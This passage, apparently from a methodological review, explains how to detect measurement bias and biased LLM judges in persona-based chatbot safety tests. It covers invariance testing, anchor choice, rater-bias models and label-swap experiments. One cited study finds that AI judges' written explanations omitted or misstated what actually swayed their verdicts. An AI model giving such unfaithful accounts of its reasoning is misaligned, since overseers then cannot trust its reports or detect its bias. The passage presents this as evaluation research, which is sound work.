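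A single faulty intercept can create a gap. In the example below, the chatbot behaves equally well with both groups, so the average trait level is 0 in each and the average scores equal the intercepts. But the judge gives the chatbot a lower tone score when the judge detects the focal group's dialect.

| Rubric question | Reference group | Focal group |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about risk | 3.2 | 3.2 |
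| Offered a resource | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Followed up | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Used a warm tone | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Average | 3.25 | 3.10 |

The average falls by 0.15 points with no difference in the trait. A real difference could produce the same drop. If every loading is 0.6 and the chatbot behaves a quarter of a standard deviation worse with the focal group, each question drops by 0.15 points. Scores on the individual questions distinguish the two cases, because the faulty intercept lowers only one question, by 0.6 points. The average can also hide a fault. If the judge also scored follow-up 0.6 points too high for the focal group, the two errors would cancel and the groups' averages would match.

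Unequal loadings cause a different problem. If one question has a loading of 0.8 for the reference group and 0.4 for the focal group, and a new version of the chatbot behaves one standard deviation better with everyone, the score on that question rises by 0.8 points for the reference group but only 0.4 for the focal group. A gap opens even though both groups benefited equally.

### Four levels of invariance

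Psychometricians distinguish four levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must match across groups | What the tester can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | The general structure only |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How much the trait varies, and how it relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average trait levels |
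| Strict | Also the error variances | The spread of raw scores, and the share beyond a cut-off |

A subgroup gap is a difference in averages, so measuring it requires scalar invariance. Most studies don't test for strict invariance because it has no bearing on average trait levels, according to *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems*, a study that links two child-behavior questionnaires. Safety testers have more reason to check it, because they often report the share of conversations that score below a threshold. If scores are normally distributed with an average of 3 in both groups, the standard deviation could still be 0.5 in one group and 1 in the other. About 2% of the first group's conversations and 16% of the second's would then score below 2. Extra noise in the judge's scores for one group could be enough to cause that difference.

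The usual test is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The tester first fits a model with the same structure in every group but separate loadings, intercepts and error variances. The tester then constrains the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts as well, then the error variances. These models are nested, meaning that each adds restrictions to the one before, so each new model can't fit the data better than the last. A large loss of fit at some step suggests that the restriction added at that step is false.

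Two indices measure the fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) shows how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated, with 1 as the best value. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the misfit relative to the model's complexity, with 0 as the best value. A common convention requires the unrestricted model to have a CFI of at least 0.90, then accepts each further level if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01 and the RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015. However, *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on the best indices or cut-offs.

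When only a few items fail, the tester can use partial invariance, which lets those items differ between groups and keeps the rest equal. In the example above, the tester would allow two intercepts for tone, one per group, and a single shared intercept for each of the other questions. The model would then correctly estimate a trait difference of zero. The raw average would still show the 0.15-point gap, so the tester should report the trait estimate and the tone result separately.

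Another option is approximate invariance, which lets every item differ slightly between groups. Wallin and Huang (2026), in their review *Differential Item Functioning: Methodological Advances in Detection, Identification, and Interpretation*, warn that its results can depend on how small the analyst assumes those differences to be, especially when the data provide little information about the common scale. They also describe a complication for personas that combine several attributes. A question may work the same way for women and men, and for native and non-native speakers, but differently for women who are non-native speakers, which tests of one attribute at a time could miss.

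### Pass/fail and ordered scores

Many safety scores are pass or fail, and a linear model fits them badly because a probability can't go below 0% or above 100%. A drop of one logit in the chatbot's conduct lowers a pass rate of 50% to 27%, but a pass rate of 98% only to about 95%. If pass rates are mostly near 98% in one group's conversations and near 50% in the other's, a linear model will find unequal loadings even when the item works identically in both groups.

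The logistic model avoids this by applying the same equation to the logit:

logit P(pass) = intercept + loading × trait

This is equivalent to the two-parameter item response model, so unequal intercepts correspond to uniform DIF and unequal loadings to non-uniform DIF. The model has no separate error variance to compare, because the pass probability already describes the randomness of the result.

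Ordered ratings need one threshold between each pair of neighboring grades, so VERA-MH's three grades need two. A judge might treat both groups alike at the lower threshold but be stricter about awarding "best practice" to one of them. A model with a single shift per item could not show that the groups are treated differently only at the upper threshold.

### Human questionnaires and language models

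Most invariance research on language models concerns questionnaires written for people. Testers who use such a questionnaire to check a simulated user's depression or personality assume the answers mean the same thing they would from a person.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) found that this assumption failed for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models tended to agree with opposite statements, such as being an introvert and being an extrovert. When 100 personas answered a 60-item personality test, none of the models reproduced the five separate traits that the test finds in people. The model of human personality did not fit any language model's answers well enough to serve as a baseline, so the researchers could not run a multi-group test.

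In the full five-trait model, GPT-4's best CFI was 0.58, but a human comparison sample, which took a different personality questionnaire, reached only 0.71. Poor fit alone therefore does not distinguish language models from people, and the missing five-trait pattern is the stronger evidence. A tester who looked only at reliability would have missed the problem, because standard reliability scores, which measure how consistent the answers to a scale's items are, were respectable for all three language models and reached 0.94 for Llama 2.

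The position paper compares how people and GPT-4 answered one item meant to measure open-mindedness, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". The item's standardized loading was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4 without a persona. Squaring the loadings gives the share of variation in answers that open-mindedness explained, which was 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4. The researchers had to drop 18 other items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. This is one item in an old model, so it illustrates the method more than it describes current models.

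A match between simulated and human averages is weak evidence that a simulated user resembles a person. Personality tests mix statements that indicate a trait with statements that indicate its opposite, so a respondent who gives the same answer to everything scores near the middle of the scale, where the human average also tends to be.

### Invariance between simulated groups

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies that ran the full sequence of tests. In each study, the researchers had GPT-4o mini play about 300 British people and compared its answers with those of about 300 real ones. They also compared the simulated men with the simulated women. Two of the questionnaires already existed, and the researchers built the other two from simulated answers. The table shows the highest level each comparison reached when the baseline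 CFI had to be at least 0.90 and no step could lower it by more than 0.01.

| Questionnaire | Real and simulated people | Simulated men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of climate change | None | None |
| Confidence with technology | Configural | Metric |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | Metric | Strict |
| Anxiety about AI | Scalar | Strict |

The abstract reports full invariance across gender in the simulated data, but only the two new questionnaires achieved it. On the climate questionnaire, forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered the CFI by about 0.18, to 0.64, so simulated men and women with the same estimated awareness evidently answered some questions differently. On the technology questionnaire, the same step lowered the CFI by 0.021, about twice the limit, but Cipriani and colleagues counted the hypothesis as supported. They also accepted scalar invariance between real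 and simulated people on the shame questionnaire, where the CFI fell by 0.011.

The better results for the new questionnaires should be treated with some caution. Cipriani and colleagues suggest that a language model may interpret items in a more standard way than people do, so scales built from its answers carry over well to people. But the way they selected items could also explain the results. They chose items that formed clear factors in the simulated answers, then used those same answers in the invariance tests, which makes a good fit to the simulated data more likely.

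Even full invariance across simulated men and women would not show that the simulation is accurate, because Cipriani and colleagues did not run the gender test on the real participants. A questionnaire could work the same way for simulated men and women but differently for real men and real women. The spread of scores differed between real and simulated people on every scale in all four studies, and strict invariance between them failed every time. This may be partly because each simulated answer was an average over three versions of the prompt, which removes some of the noise found in a single human answer.

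In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) simulated employees who rated their engagement, psychological safety, creativity and trust in their team over six workdays. They recreated the employees for six nations by shifting their personality traits in line with published cultural differences. The correlations among the four ratings differed from the overall pattern by only 0.014 to 0.038 on average, and they call this "exceptionally strong" measurement invariance.

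Similar correlations are much weaker evidence than that. Adding half a point to every rating in one nation would leave all its correlations unchanged, so this comparison cannot detect unequal intercepts. The researchers had only one rating of each state per day and fitted no factor model, so they had no loadings or intercepts to compare. The study's design probably also produced some of the similarity. The rating prompt gave the model each employee's usual level on every scale, which the researchers had calculated from personality with a fixed formula. Shifting a whole nation's traits changes the averages of those levels but not the correlations among them.

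### When uniform answers pass the test

In the same study, Gemma 3 27B barely distinguished between the six nations, whereas the much smaller Gemma 3 4B distinguished them strongly. A model that ignored nationality would have the same loadings, intercepts and error variances in every nation, so it would pass every invariance test except for chance failures. That result would correctly describe the simulator but would not be evidence about the people it represents. For example, a simulator that ignores gender would hide the DIF that the depression question about crying spells shows in real people.

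Weakly related answers can also make invariance look better than it is. In a one-trait model with standardized scores, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. If both items have loadings of 0.6 in one group and 0.3 in the other, the correlations are 0.36 and 0.09, and with 300 respondents per group the difference is about 3.5 standard errors. If the loadings are instead 0.2 and 0.1, they still differ by a factor of two, but the correlations are 0.04 and 0.01 and differ by only about 0.4 standard errors. A simulator with these weaker loadings would probably pass the test for equal loadings because its items hardly measure the trait in either group.

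Low variation within groups can have the opposite effect, because it makes even a small intercept difference large relative to the spread of answers. If a simulator plays all members of a group almost identically but plays each group slightly differently, its answers will fail the scalar test more easily than real people's answers would.

A tester can check for these problems by lowering one item's scores by half a point for one group and rerunning the analysis. If the analysis still finds invariance, finding it in the original data means little. This check won't detect a simulator that ignores the group, so the tester also needs to compare the loadings, intercepts and spread with those in human data from each group.

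### Whether the fit statistics matter at all

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, reject this whole approach for simulated personality, calling it "both trivial and irrelevant". They argue first that invariance is hard to achieve even between human populations. Personality tests often fit poorly across countries, and we can hardly expect a simulation to match people more closely than people in different countries match one another. They also argue that invariance tests cannot show gradual progress, since a simulator could improve a great deal and still fail. They instead compare how average personality scores change with age in simulated and real people, and find that more detailed personas bring the two patterns closer together.

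The second reason is persuasive for a developer who wants to improve a simulator. A tester who reports a subgroup gap has a different problem, because the claim depends on whether equal scores mean equal treatment. If human groups also fail the test, comparisons of their averages are doubtful too, but that doesn't make the simulated comparison any safer. Comparing age curves doesn't avoid the problem, because it assumes that a score means the same thing for a simulated person as for a real one.

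Besides a pass or fail verdict, the analysis can estimate how far each intercept differs between groups, and a tester can track that number from one version of a simulator to the next. Still, the objection is a good reason not to treat a CFI drop of 0.011 as a failure and one of 0.009 as a success. It is more useful to know how large a gap the unequal intercepts would create.

### A shift in every item

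The more serious limit would remain even with perfect data. For example, the chatbot might pass three rubric questions 73%, 50% and 27% of the time (logits of 1, 0 and −1) in an average conversation with the reference group. If every logit is 0.5 lower in an average conversation with the focal group, the rates are 62%, 38% and 18%.

One explanation is that the chatbot behaves 0.5 logits worse with the focal group. Another is that it behaves equally well with both groups, but the judge is stricter with the focal group and makes every question 0.5 logits harder to pass. Both explanations predict exactly the same results:

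- worse conduct: logit = (trait − 0.5) + intercept
- harder questions: logit = trait + (intercept − 0.5)

Wallin and Huang show that this holds for the full pattern of responses, not only for the averages. A tester can add any constant to one group's trait and subtract that constant times each item's loading from the item's intercept for that group, without changing the probability of any result. More conversations would measure the three pass rates more precisely but would not help distinguish between the two explanations. More questions would not help either if the judge is stricter on those too.

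The same is true of the linear model. If a bias lowers each item's intercept in proportion to the item's loading, a model with equal intercepts and a lower trait average fits the data perfectly. The rubric then passes the test for scalar invariance, and the tester reports the bias as a real gap. Scalar invariance is necessary for comparing averages, but the statistical test for it shows only that the items are consistent with one another.

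For this reason, DIF is a relative property. In the Rasch model, where all items have the same loading, the data show how the difference in difficulty between two items changes from one group to the other, but not how much each item changed. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) credits this result to Bechger and Maris, who in 2015 proposed testing pairs of items instead of single items. If the tone question becomes 0.6 logits harder relative to the follow-up question, either or both may have shifted. If their relative difficulty stays the same, both may be unchanged, or both may have shifted equally.

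### What an anchor decides

Analysts usually resolve the ambiguity with anchors. In the Rasch model, one anchor is enough to fix the position of the scale, and analysts can choose it using earlier research, expert judgment or a preliminary analysis. Wallin and Huang stress that an anchor is only assumed to be invariant. A wrong anchor still produces a scale and a full set of results.

In their five-item example, the first three items work identically in both groups, and the last two are 0.6 and 0.8 logits easier for the focal group. The table shows their choice of anchor and two others. Positive numbers mean that an item is easier for the focal group, or that the focal group has a higher trait level.

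| Assumption | Estimated DIF, items 1 to 5 | Trait difference |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 is invariant | 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0 |
| Item 4 is invariant | −0.6, −0.6, −0.6, 0, 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Item 5 is invariant | −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2, 0 | 0.8 |
| DIF averages zero | −0.28, −0.28, −0.28, 0.32, 0.52 | 0.28 |

All four rows fit the data equally well. A tester could report that the chatbot treats the groups alike or that it treats the focal group 0.8 logits better, depending only on the assumption.

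The first row looks most natural because it shows DIF in the fewest items. Several modern methods turn this intuition into a rule, for instance by choosing the scale that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF values. In the Rasch model, that scale sets the median DIF to zero, which gives the right answer here. The rule works because most of the items are unbiased, which the data cannot confirm.

Adding anchors makes the scale more precise if they are sound, but also raises the risk of including a faulty one. Matching conversations on the total rubric score is still a choice of anchors, because it uses every item as one. According to *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees*, the total is a good basis for matching only if no item has differential item functioning (DIF) or if the DIF favoring one group cancels out the DIF favoring the other.

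### Purification and its circularity

Purification uses the usual remedy, removing flagged items, to find good anchors. The analyst starts with all the items as anchors, drops the flagged ones, refits the model and tests every item again, repeating these steps until the anchor set stops changing.

This works well when a few bad items stand out from many good ones. When most items are bad, it can choose the wrong ones. For example, a rubric might have five questions that should show no difference in the chatbot's conduct. The first two are sound, but the judge makes the third and fourth 0.6 logits harder for the focal group and the fifth 0.8 logits harder. The analyst flags any question that differs from the anchors' average by more than 0.3 logits.

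1. With all five questions as anchors, the average shift is −0.4. Relative to this average, the questions differ by 0.4, 0.4, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.4, so the analyst removes the first, second and fifth.
2. With the third and fourth as anchors, the average shift is −0.6. The fifth question now differs by only −0.2 and returns to the anchor set.
3. With the third, fourth and fifth as anchors, the average shift is −0.67. Only the first and second questions exceed the limit, so the set no longer changes.

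The procedure ends with the three biased questions as anchors and flags the two sound ones as faulty. It also attributes the judge's bias to the chatbot, whose conduct appears 0.67 logits worse with the focal group. These errors arise from circular reasoning, since the current anchors determine which questions look faulty and those results determine the next anchors. Wallin and Huang therefore caution that a stable set of anchors does not prove that the anchors are invariant.

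In *Anchor Point Selection*, Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) note that common anchor methods assume either that DIF cancels out across the items or that most items have none. With real data, an analyst can't test either assumption beforehand or check afterwards whether the choice of anchors succeeded. Their method shifts one group's scale past the other's and looks for the position where a few items account for most of the DIF. If the items fall into clusters, the method can reveal several plausible positions, but the analyst still has to decide which cluster to trust.

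Strobl and colleagues point out that the second assumption can seem plausible for exams, because experts put so much work into the questions. It is much less plausible for a persona test, where a single judge often scores the whole rubric and a single simulated user writes all the user messages in a conversation. If the judge is biased against a dialect, or the simulated user is vaguer when it plays one group, that may well affect most of the scores. A tester can repeat the analysis with different anchors to see how much the gap depends on the choice, but every anchor the judge scored may share its bias.

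### Evidence that fixes the scale

To resolve the ambiguity, the tester needs something known to be equal across groups for reasons other than the scores. The most direct way to get it is to have the judge score the same responses under swapped group labels, since the chatbot's conduct is then identical for each group. A simple program can also check the answers to some rubric questions, such as whether the chatbot gave a hotline number. If scores on the other questions shift between groups relative to the checked question, the judge is a likely cause, though the chatbot may also have treated the groups differently in ways the program does not check.

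Each kind of evidence determines only part of the scale. Swapping labels measures the judge's reaction to the label, but not whether the simulated user made one group's conversations harder. In the three-question example, suppose the judge is 0.3 logits stricter on every question when identical responses carry the focal group's label. If that strictness carries over to the original conversations, it accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5-logit gap. The other 0.2 could come from the chatbot, the simulated user's messages, or the judge reacting to the wording in a way the label alone did not trigger.

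## Whether the judge treats groups differently

A judge distorts a subgroup gap mainly when it is stricter toward one group than another. Psychometricians call this differential rater functioning. They measure it as a departure from the judge's general strictness, so a tester has to estimate both the general strictness and the departure.

### Strictness toward everyone

Language models differ widely in how strictly they score. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest averaged 189 points below them. Yet all 12 correlated about equally well with the human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56, because a constant shift doesn't change a correlation. In a second collection, of English essays each scored by two trained people, the human averages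 differed by about 1% of the score range, while the strictest and most lenient models differed by 15–33%.

The judge's general strictness can still produce a false gap if it changes partway through a test. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider, and strictness shifted in all five. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points. A tester who scored the reference group's conversations before such an update and the focal group's after it would report a large disparity caused entirely by the update. Scoring both groups with one version of the judge, in mixed order, prevents this. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays reliably detected four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest, of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

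A judge's strictness can also depend on the quality of what it scores. On two of the four sets of English essays, every model was more generous to weak essays than to strong ones, relative to the human raters. Another set showed no such pattern, and the last showed the reverse. A judge that is more generous to weak work would shrink a real gap between well-handled and badly handled conversations, even if it had no information about the users. The essays came without demographic data, so Sunkavalli could not test whether any model was stricter toward one group of students.

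### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model separates these influences. It extends the Rasch model with a term for the rater, and a "facet" is anything that affects the score, such as the conversation, the rubric question or the judge. For a persona test, it can be written as:

ln(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

- p_k is the probability that the judge gives grade k, and p_(k−1) is the probability of the grade just below it.
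- θ_n is how well the tested model behaved in conversation n.
- δ_i is the difficulty of rubric question i.
- α_j is the general strictness of judge j.
- τ_k is the threshold for grade k, or how hard it is to reach that grade from the one below.

All the terms are in logits, so they can be added and subtracted. Suppose a conversation has a quality of 1, the question a difficulty of 1.2, the judge a strictness of 0.7 and the grade a threshold of 0.5. The result is 1 − 1.2 − 0.7 − 0.5 = −1.4 logits. If the judge is choosing between that grade and the one below it, it gives the higher one about 20% of the time.

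To test for differential rater functioning, the analyst adds a term for each combination of judge and group:

ln(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k − β_jm

β_jm is the extra strictness of judge j toward group m. If it is zero for every group, the judge is equally strict with all groups. Researchers often report it as an odds ratio, exp(β_jm), which is the number that divides the odds of the higher grade. A β_jm of 0.4 gives an odds ratio of about 1.5. In the example, the odds of the higher grade fall from 0.25 to 0.25/1.5 = 0.167, and its probability falls from 20% to about 14%. The same β_jm would lower a 50% probability to 40%.

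When a bias shifts every item, one judge's scores alone cannot show whether β is positive for the focal group or θ is lower in that group's conversations. Adding judges shows only how their biases differ, because any bias they all share ends up in θ. One solution is to have people rate the conversations and use their ratings as anchors.

### Nine models rating hate speech

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies this analysis to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment insults a group or calls for violence against it. Here, θ is the hatefulness of a comment, and a strict rater is less likely than others to call a given comment hateful.

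The researchers had nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer the same questions about 5,990 comments. At least four people had rated each comment, and at least 75% of them agreed on which group it targeted. The analysis fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at the values estimated from human ratings. It then estimated each model's general strictness and its extra strictness for comments about each of 14 groups.

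All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median human rater. On top of that general difference, 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group had a significant term of their own. Even with a lenient 10% threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about 13. Some of the patterns held across models:

- For comments targeting Muslims, every model had an odds ratio below 1, meaning that it set a lower bar for calling them hateful than its general strictness predicted.
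- For comments targeting Jewish people, most models also had odds ratios below 1.
- For comments targeting gay people, the odds ratios were generally above 1.
- For comments targeting Black people, the more capable models generally set a higher bar than expected, and all the less capable ones set a lower bar.

Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the most statistically significant terms. Each model gave almost 60,000 answers, so even a small effect could be significant. For comparison, reversing the order of the ten questions made GPT-OSS 120B stricter overall, with an odds ratio of 1.84.

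An ordinary agreement check would have missed most of this. When Sachdeva and Boudol used the models' answers to set the scale instead, the hatefulness scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human ones. A judge can therefore rank responses in nearly the right order overall and still be stricter toward some groups.

The group terms do not prove that the models were reacting to the group itself, because each group had different comments. For example, comments about Muslims might mention deportation more often, and comments about gay people might contain slurs more often. A model that rated mentions of deportation as more hateful than people did, and slurs as less hateful, would then produce the same pattern. The groups were also the targets of the comments, so the results do not show whether a model that readily rates comments as hateful toward Muslims would score a chatbot's answer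 differently when the user is Muslim.

### The people who set the scale

The human ratings that fixed the scale could also have a group bias. Suppose people underrated the hatefulness of comments about Muslims by 0.3 logits relative to comments about other groups. Every unbiased model would then appear to set too low a bar for those comments, with an odds ratio of exp(−0.3) = 0.74. A bias in the human scale would therefore explain the agreement among all nine models on anti-Muslim comments as well as a bias shared by the models would.

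*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports that each comment in the corpus had about four raters, and that the original analysis corrected for each rater's general strictness. That correction can't remove a bias toward one group that most of the raters share.

Evidence suggests that human raters' judgments differ by group. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and von Vacano, 2022) found that raters were more sensitive to comments targeting their own racial group, even after controlling for how hateful the comments were. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) found that raters who identified as African American or LGBTQ judged comments differently from other raters in several cases.

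We can't tell from either result which raters were right. People who belong to a group may recognize a coded insult that others miss, in which case the average rating is too low. A tester who uses people to check a judge should therefore recruit raters from both the reference and focal groups and report their ratings separately. If the two sets of raters disagree about how well the chatbot treated the focal group, the estimate of the judge's bias depends on whose ratings the tester uses.

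### Swapping the user's label

A tester can avoid much of this dependence on human ratings with a label-swap test, in which the judge scores the same responses under each group's label. Any consistent difference is the judge's error, unless the label changes what a good answer would be. In a persona test, the procedure is:

1. Take a sample of finished conversations from both groups.
2. Have the judge score each one with the reference group's label, with the focal group's label, and with no label, several times each and in separate sessions.
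3. Subtract each conversation's average score under the reference label from its average under the focal label, then average these differences.

An average of −3 points would mean the judge scores the same behavior three points lower when the user is labeled as a member of the focal group. The scores without a label show which of the two labels causes the difference. The test needs conversations from both groups because a label's effect on the score may depend on what the user wrote.

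The same method works for wording. A tester can rewrite the user's messages from a dialect into standard English, leave the chatbot's replies unchanged, and see whether the judge's scores change. The rewriting has to preserve the meaning, or the replies may no longer fit the messages.

### Two tests of judges with race and gender cues

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports a label-swap test of six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Each judge chose the better of two answers to a factual question, or the better of two stories. A sentence after each pair described each author, for example as male or female, and the researchers then swapped the descriptions. They used 100 pairs of each type and measured how much the swap changed the share of pairs in which the judge chose the first answer.

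Gender labels moved this share by −6 to +4 percentage points, with positive numbers favoring male authors. Labels for Black and White authors moved it by −3 to +8 points, with positive numbers favoring Black authors. Other labels had much larger effects. When judging stories, Qwen3-235B favored authors described as educated by 74 points, and Claude 3 Haiku favored stories dated 2025 over those dated 1950 by 71 points.

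Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges are effectively insensitive to gender and neutral on ethnicity, which is a little stronger than 100 pairs can support. If ten of the 100 verdicts changed when the labels were swapped, the standard error of the net shift would be about three points, so the test could easily miss a real shift of five points. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out, so a judge that favored women in ten pairs and men in ten others would show a net shift of zero. The net shift is the right measure for the effect on an average gap, but it can hide unfair treatment in particular kinds of conversation.

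The judges' explanations did not reliably show what had influenced their choices. Claude 3 Haiku favored educated authors by 65 points when judging stories, yet education appeared in only 1.5% of its explanations. Ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3's explanations for factual answers, although the labels moved its choices by only three points. A tester who relies on the explanations to detect bias could therefore miss it, or suspect it where there is little.

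Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, report effects that look far larger. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts with pairs of responses for which people had chosen the better one. The researchers added a statement of identity, such as "I am a woman" or "I am black", to the start of only the better response. They then counted how many of a judge's originally correct choices became wrong.

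| Type of judge | Gender statement | Race statement |
|---|---|---|
| 11 models that write out a verdict | 8.9–27.8% | 12.7–40.4% |
| 7 reward models, which output only a score | 15.2–35.2% | 18.0–55.0% |

These percentages compare a response that contains an identity statement with one that doesn't, so they do not measure a preference for one group over another. A judge may penalize an answer to a coding question for opening with "I am black" and penalize "I am white" just as much. Haq and Saldías found a similar pattern in refusals, where adding any profile had twice the effect of changing the race in it.

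The percentages also include some changes unrelated to identity, because any small edit may reverse a judge's choice when that choice is uncertain. Across all 12 types of bias in the benchmark, the edits turned 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct choices into wrong ones and 291 wrong choices into correct ones. Zhou and colleagues found that the imbalance was statistically significant for almost every judge, so the edits did have a systematic effect, but the share of correct choices that became wrong overstates it.

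Neither study establishes how a judge behaves in a persona test, because both attach the identity to the author of the response rather than the user, and most of the judges are older models. The results show that the size of an apparent bias depends heavily on the comparison, so a tester should swap one group's label for the other's, using the judge and rubric from the actual test.

### Hiding the group from the judge

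If a judge reacts to the group label, the obvious remedy is to remove it. Eloundou and colleagues did this in OpenAI's study of first-person fairness after a first attempt failed. They used GPT-4o to judge whether a pair of responses, one to each group, reflected a harmful stereotype. When they told the judge which group had received which response, it called nearly any difference harmful, and it often called the same pair harmful again when they swapped the groups. These verdicts contradict each other, since a stereotype that fits one assignment should not also fit the opposite one.

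In the final version, the researchers give the judge the two responses without identifying who received them. The judge labels whether giving the first to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would. The researchers then match these labels to the actual groups. They also present each pair in both orders and average the results, because a judge may favor whichever response comes first.

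Some testers still tell the judge which group a person belongs to. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), the judge's instructions identify one of two equally qualified candidates as a member of a privileged group and the other as a member of a marginalized one. The researchers acknowledge that this could prime the judge to see a demographic motive, but argue that it does little harm because the judge only records which candidate the response favored. Their argument is plausible when the response names a winner, but less so when the judge has to rate something subjective, such as warmth.

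Removing the label does not always hide the group. The chatbot may greet the user by name, or the user may mention a wife, a church or a neighborhood. Eloundou and colleagues filtered out the small fraction of prompts and responses that implied a gender or race. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) instead replaced words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones and had the judge, GPT-4o, rate the texts again. The pattern of gender differences across 19 categories of persuasive language hardly changed, with correlations of 0.99 between the original and neutral versions. Replacing GPT-4o with Qwen2.5 72B changed the pattern more, with correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments.

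A constant shift does not change a correlation, however, so a tester who uses this check should also report how much replacing the words changes the average gap.

### Checking the judge against people, group by group

A judge that cannot see the group may still be less accurate about some groups than others. Eloundou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of human raters on 50 pairs of responses for gender, and ran similar checks for three comparisons by race. In each race check, half the raters came from one of the two groups being compared and half from the other. They also tried other models as judges, including Llama 3.1 405B.

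| Groups compared | GPT-4o: correlation with people | GPT-4o: same direction as people | Llama 3.1 405B: correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% | 0.82 |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% | 0.77 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% | 0.69 |

"Same direction" means the judge and the average person agreed on which way the stereotype ran. Eloundou and colleagues give this figure less weight than the correlation, because the direction means little when both ratings are close to zero.

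The low correlation for Hispanic names, 0.34, is imprecise. With about 50 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.6. Disagreement among the human raters probably doesn't fully explain the low value, though, because Llama matched the same human ratings twice as well. Eloundou and colleagues conclude that judges from other model families do not agree substantially better with people, which is true for the other three comparisons but not for Hispanic names.

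The differences in accuracy limit what can be concluded about race from the study. The judge found lower rates of harmful stereotypes for race than for gender. ChatGPT may stereotype less by race, or GPT-4o may be worse at recognizing racial stereotypes. The researchers warn readers to take the weaker correlations into account. A single agreement figure for all four comparisons would have hidden this problem.

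### When the judge needs the persona

Hiding the persona from the judge is a mistake when the right answer depends on it. If a parent asks how much medicine to give a toddler and the chatbot gives the adult dose, the error is dangerous, but a judge that isn't told about the toddler would mark the answer correct. If the chatbot rightly refuses to help a 14-year-old plan a three-day fast, a judge that isn't told the user's age may mark the refusal as unhelpful.

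A tester can divide each persona into facts that affect the right answer and facts that do not, and show the judge only those that do. In the eating-disorder study by Wang and colleagues, for example, advice about eating less is more dangerous for a user with a very low body mass index, so the judge needs to know the user's index. The user's race has no obvious bearing on whether such advice is safe, so the tester can leave it out.

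Putting the relevant facts into the rubric is often better than describing the user to the judge. If the user is pregnant, the tester can ask whether the answer warned against a particular drug, rather than telling the judge about the pregnancy and asking whether the answer was safe. An expert decides beforehand what a safe answer must contain for each persona, and the judge only checks for it. The judge's assumptions about pregnant women then have less effect on the score, but the method works only for requirements that the expert anticipated.

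Some attributes, such as age, can both justify a different answer and bias the judge. The label-swap test still works for these attributes, but the correct score difference is no longer zero. Suppose clinicians rate a set of answers about dieting ten points lower when the user is 15 than when the user is 35, and the judge rates the same answers 18 points lower. By the clinicians' standard, ten of those points are justified, and the other eight show that the judge is too strict toward answers given to teenagers.

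Outside safety, people may disagree about whether a chatbot should adapt to the user at all. Eloundou and colleagues write that a name is an unreliable guide to someone's background, which is a reason for a chatbot to ignore it, but that adapting to a user's background may make answers more useful in some contexts. OpenAI wrote in *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) that it wants ChatGPT to tailor its responses to users' preferences without introducing harmful bias. One of its examples is a story with a female protagonist for a user with a female-sounding name, which some users might welcome and others might not. If the rubric has no rule for such cases, the judge will apply its own, which will partly determine the measured gap.

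### Judges told to rate as members of a group

A tester who worries that a judge applies one group's standards to everyone might tell it to rate each response as a member of the user's group would. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether such instructions work. They used 7,210 tweets, Reddit comments and work emails that 971 people had rated for intimacy, offensiveness or politeness on a five-point scale. For each text, they compared a demographic group's ratings with the probabilities that each of 23 open-weight models assigned to the five options, with and without an instruction to answer as a member of that group.

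Without the instruction, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people, and about equally close to those of women and men. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, models trained to follow instructions matched White raters better than Black raters by 0.047 on average. That difference is equivalent to moving about 19% of the ratings by one step on the five-point scale.

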